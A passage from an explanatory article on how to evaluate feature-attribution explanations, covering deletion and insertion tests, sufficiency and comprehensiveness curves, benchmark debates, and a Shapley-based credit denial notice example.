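|---|---|---|
| Average lead over random order | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Standard deviation across series | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Range of the average over five seeds | 0.216–0.263 | 0.269–0.284 |

With 30 series, these figures give 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.11 to 0.44 for insertion. The attributions are clearly better than random order on average, but the spread is large. Kechyn warns against assuming that the method explains every series equally well. If the leads are normally distributed, the attributions would do worse than random order for about one series in five on deletion and one in four on insertion.

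The five seeds change only the background data that SHAP uses for comparison. The 30 series and the trained model stay the same, so the narrow ranges don't show how much the result would vary with other series or a retrained model. The use of SHAP's background data also suggests that the test ranked inputs by SHAP scores. If so, the test provides little evidence about the paper's main method, which reveals whole groups of inputs in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes.

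Scores can also vary systematically across inputs. Dhaini and colleagues tested six attribution methods on five language models and found that every method could give significantly more faithful explanations for one gender than for the other. The differences persisted even when they trained the models only on an unbiased dataset. When an explanation affects people, the report should also include the average score for each group.

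### Curves instead of one total

Compactness and faithfulness are easiest to judge together by plotting the sufficiency gap and the comprehensiveness at every selection size, for both the explanation and the controls. The table gives these values for two rankings of the parts of the bird photograph and for the average over all random selections. The first ranking is head, wing, tail, sky, branch, border, and the second is wing, tail, head, sky, branch, border.

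| Regions selected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap, head first | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap, wing first | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap, random | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, head first | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness, wing first | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
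| Comprehensiveness, random | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The curves show that one region is enough to keep the prediction if the ranking puts the head first, and two are enough if it puts the wing first. Breaking the prediction takes two regions in the first ranking and three in the second. The table doesn't fix a tolerance, so readers can apply their own.

The random rows also show that a result below chance doesn't prove an explanation wrong. The wing and tail are a complete reason for the prediction, yet removing them has no effect. Removing two random regions lowers the probability by 0.13 on average, so a reader who saw only the comprehensiveness score would reject a correct explanation. Readers can avoid this mistake by also checking the sufficiency gap, which is 0.05 for the wing and tail and 0.54 for two random regions.

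A weighted total loses this information. Suppose we start with comprehensiveness, then subtract the sufficiency gap and 0.05 for each selected region. The selection {head, wing} gets 0.85 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.70, and {head, wing, tail, sky} gets 0.90 − 0 − 0.20 = 0.70. Their totals are equal, although the first is the shortest way to break the prediction and the second lists everything the classifier uses. For the same classifier, the longer selection scores higher with a penalty of 0.04 per region, and the shorter one scores higher with 0.06.

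### Standard benchmarks or a stated use

Sun and colleagues argue for standard, automated evaluation. New explanation methods appear faster than anyone can test them on people, and such studies are expensive and sometimes contradict each other. An automated benchmark gives every method the same test, and anyone can repeat it. They also argue that an explanation that fails on faithfulness shouldn't go on to human trials, because it could hide a model's flaws.

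Supporters of benchmarks don't necessarily want to pick a single best method. Hesse and colleagues calculate an overall score but doubt that one score is enough to compare methods properly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a reporting checklist and recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

Shanklin and colleagues think the tests disagree mainly because they check different claims, not because measurement is imperfect. They rewrite eight existing tests in a common form and find that some check whether the scores predict how much the output will change, some check whether the model's prediction depends on the named features, and some check whether those features are enough to produce the prediction. Explanations don't specify which of these claims is being made. If they are right, averaging the tests can't bring us closer to an explanation's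 true faithfulness, and we first have to say what the explanation is for.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a form of Shapley value to choose which reasons to give an applicant who is refused credit. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect, assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

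The notice accurately reports which factors have the largest shares of the score under the Shapley rule, but it is a poor guide to which single correction would help the applicant most. Which of these matters depends on the purpose of the notice, not on a benchmark result.

The purpose can also rule out some tests. Retraining tests, for example, are no use for checking one applicant's notice. They only measure how informative a method's selections are on average, according to a catalogue of metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

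Stating a purpose doesn't always settle the choice. Ranking factors by what a single correction would achieve works in the example above, but it fails if the lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one of two bad factors leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit, as with the bird's head when the wing and tail are visible. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask whoever uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of the score should decide which reasons an applicant sees, but they don't propose a replacement.

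A benchmark can still match the selection sizes, run the controls, repeat the tests with several seeds and publish the full curves. A lender, a doctor and a developer could then use the same results and reasonably choose different explanation methods.
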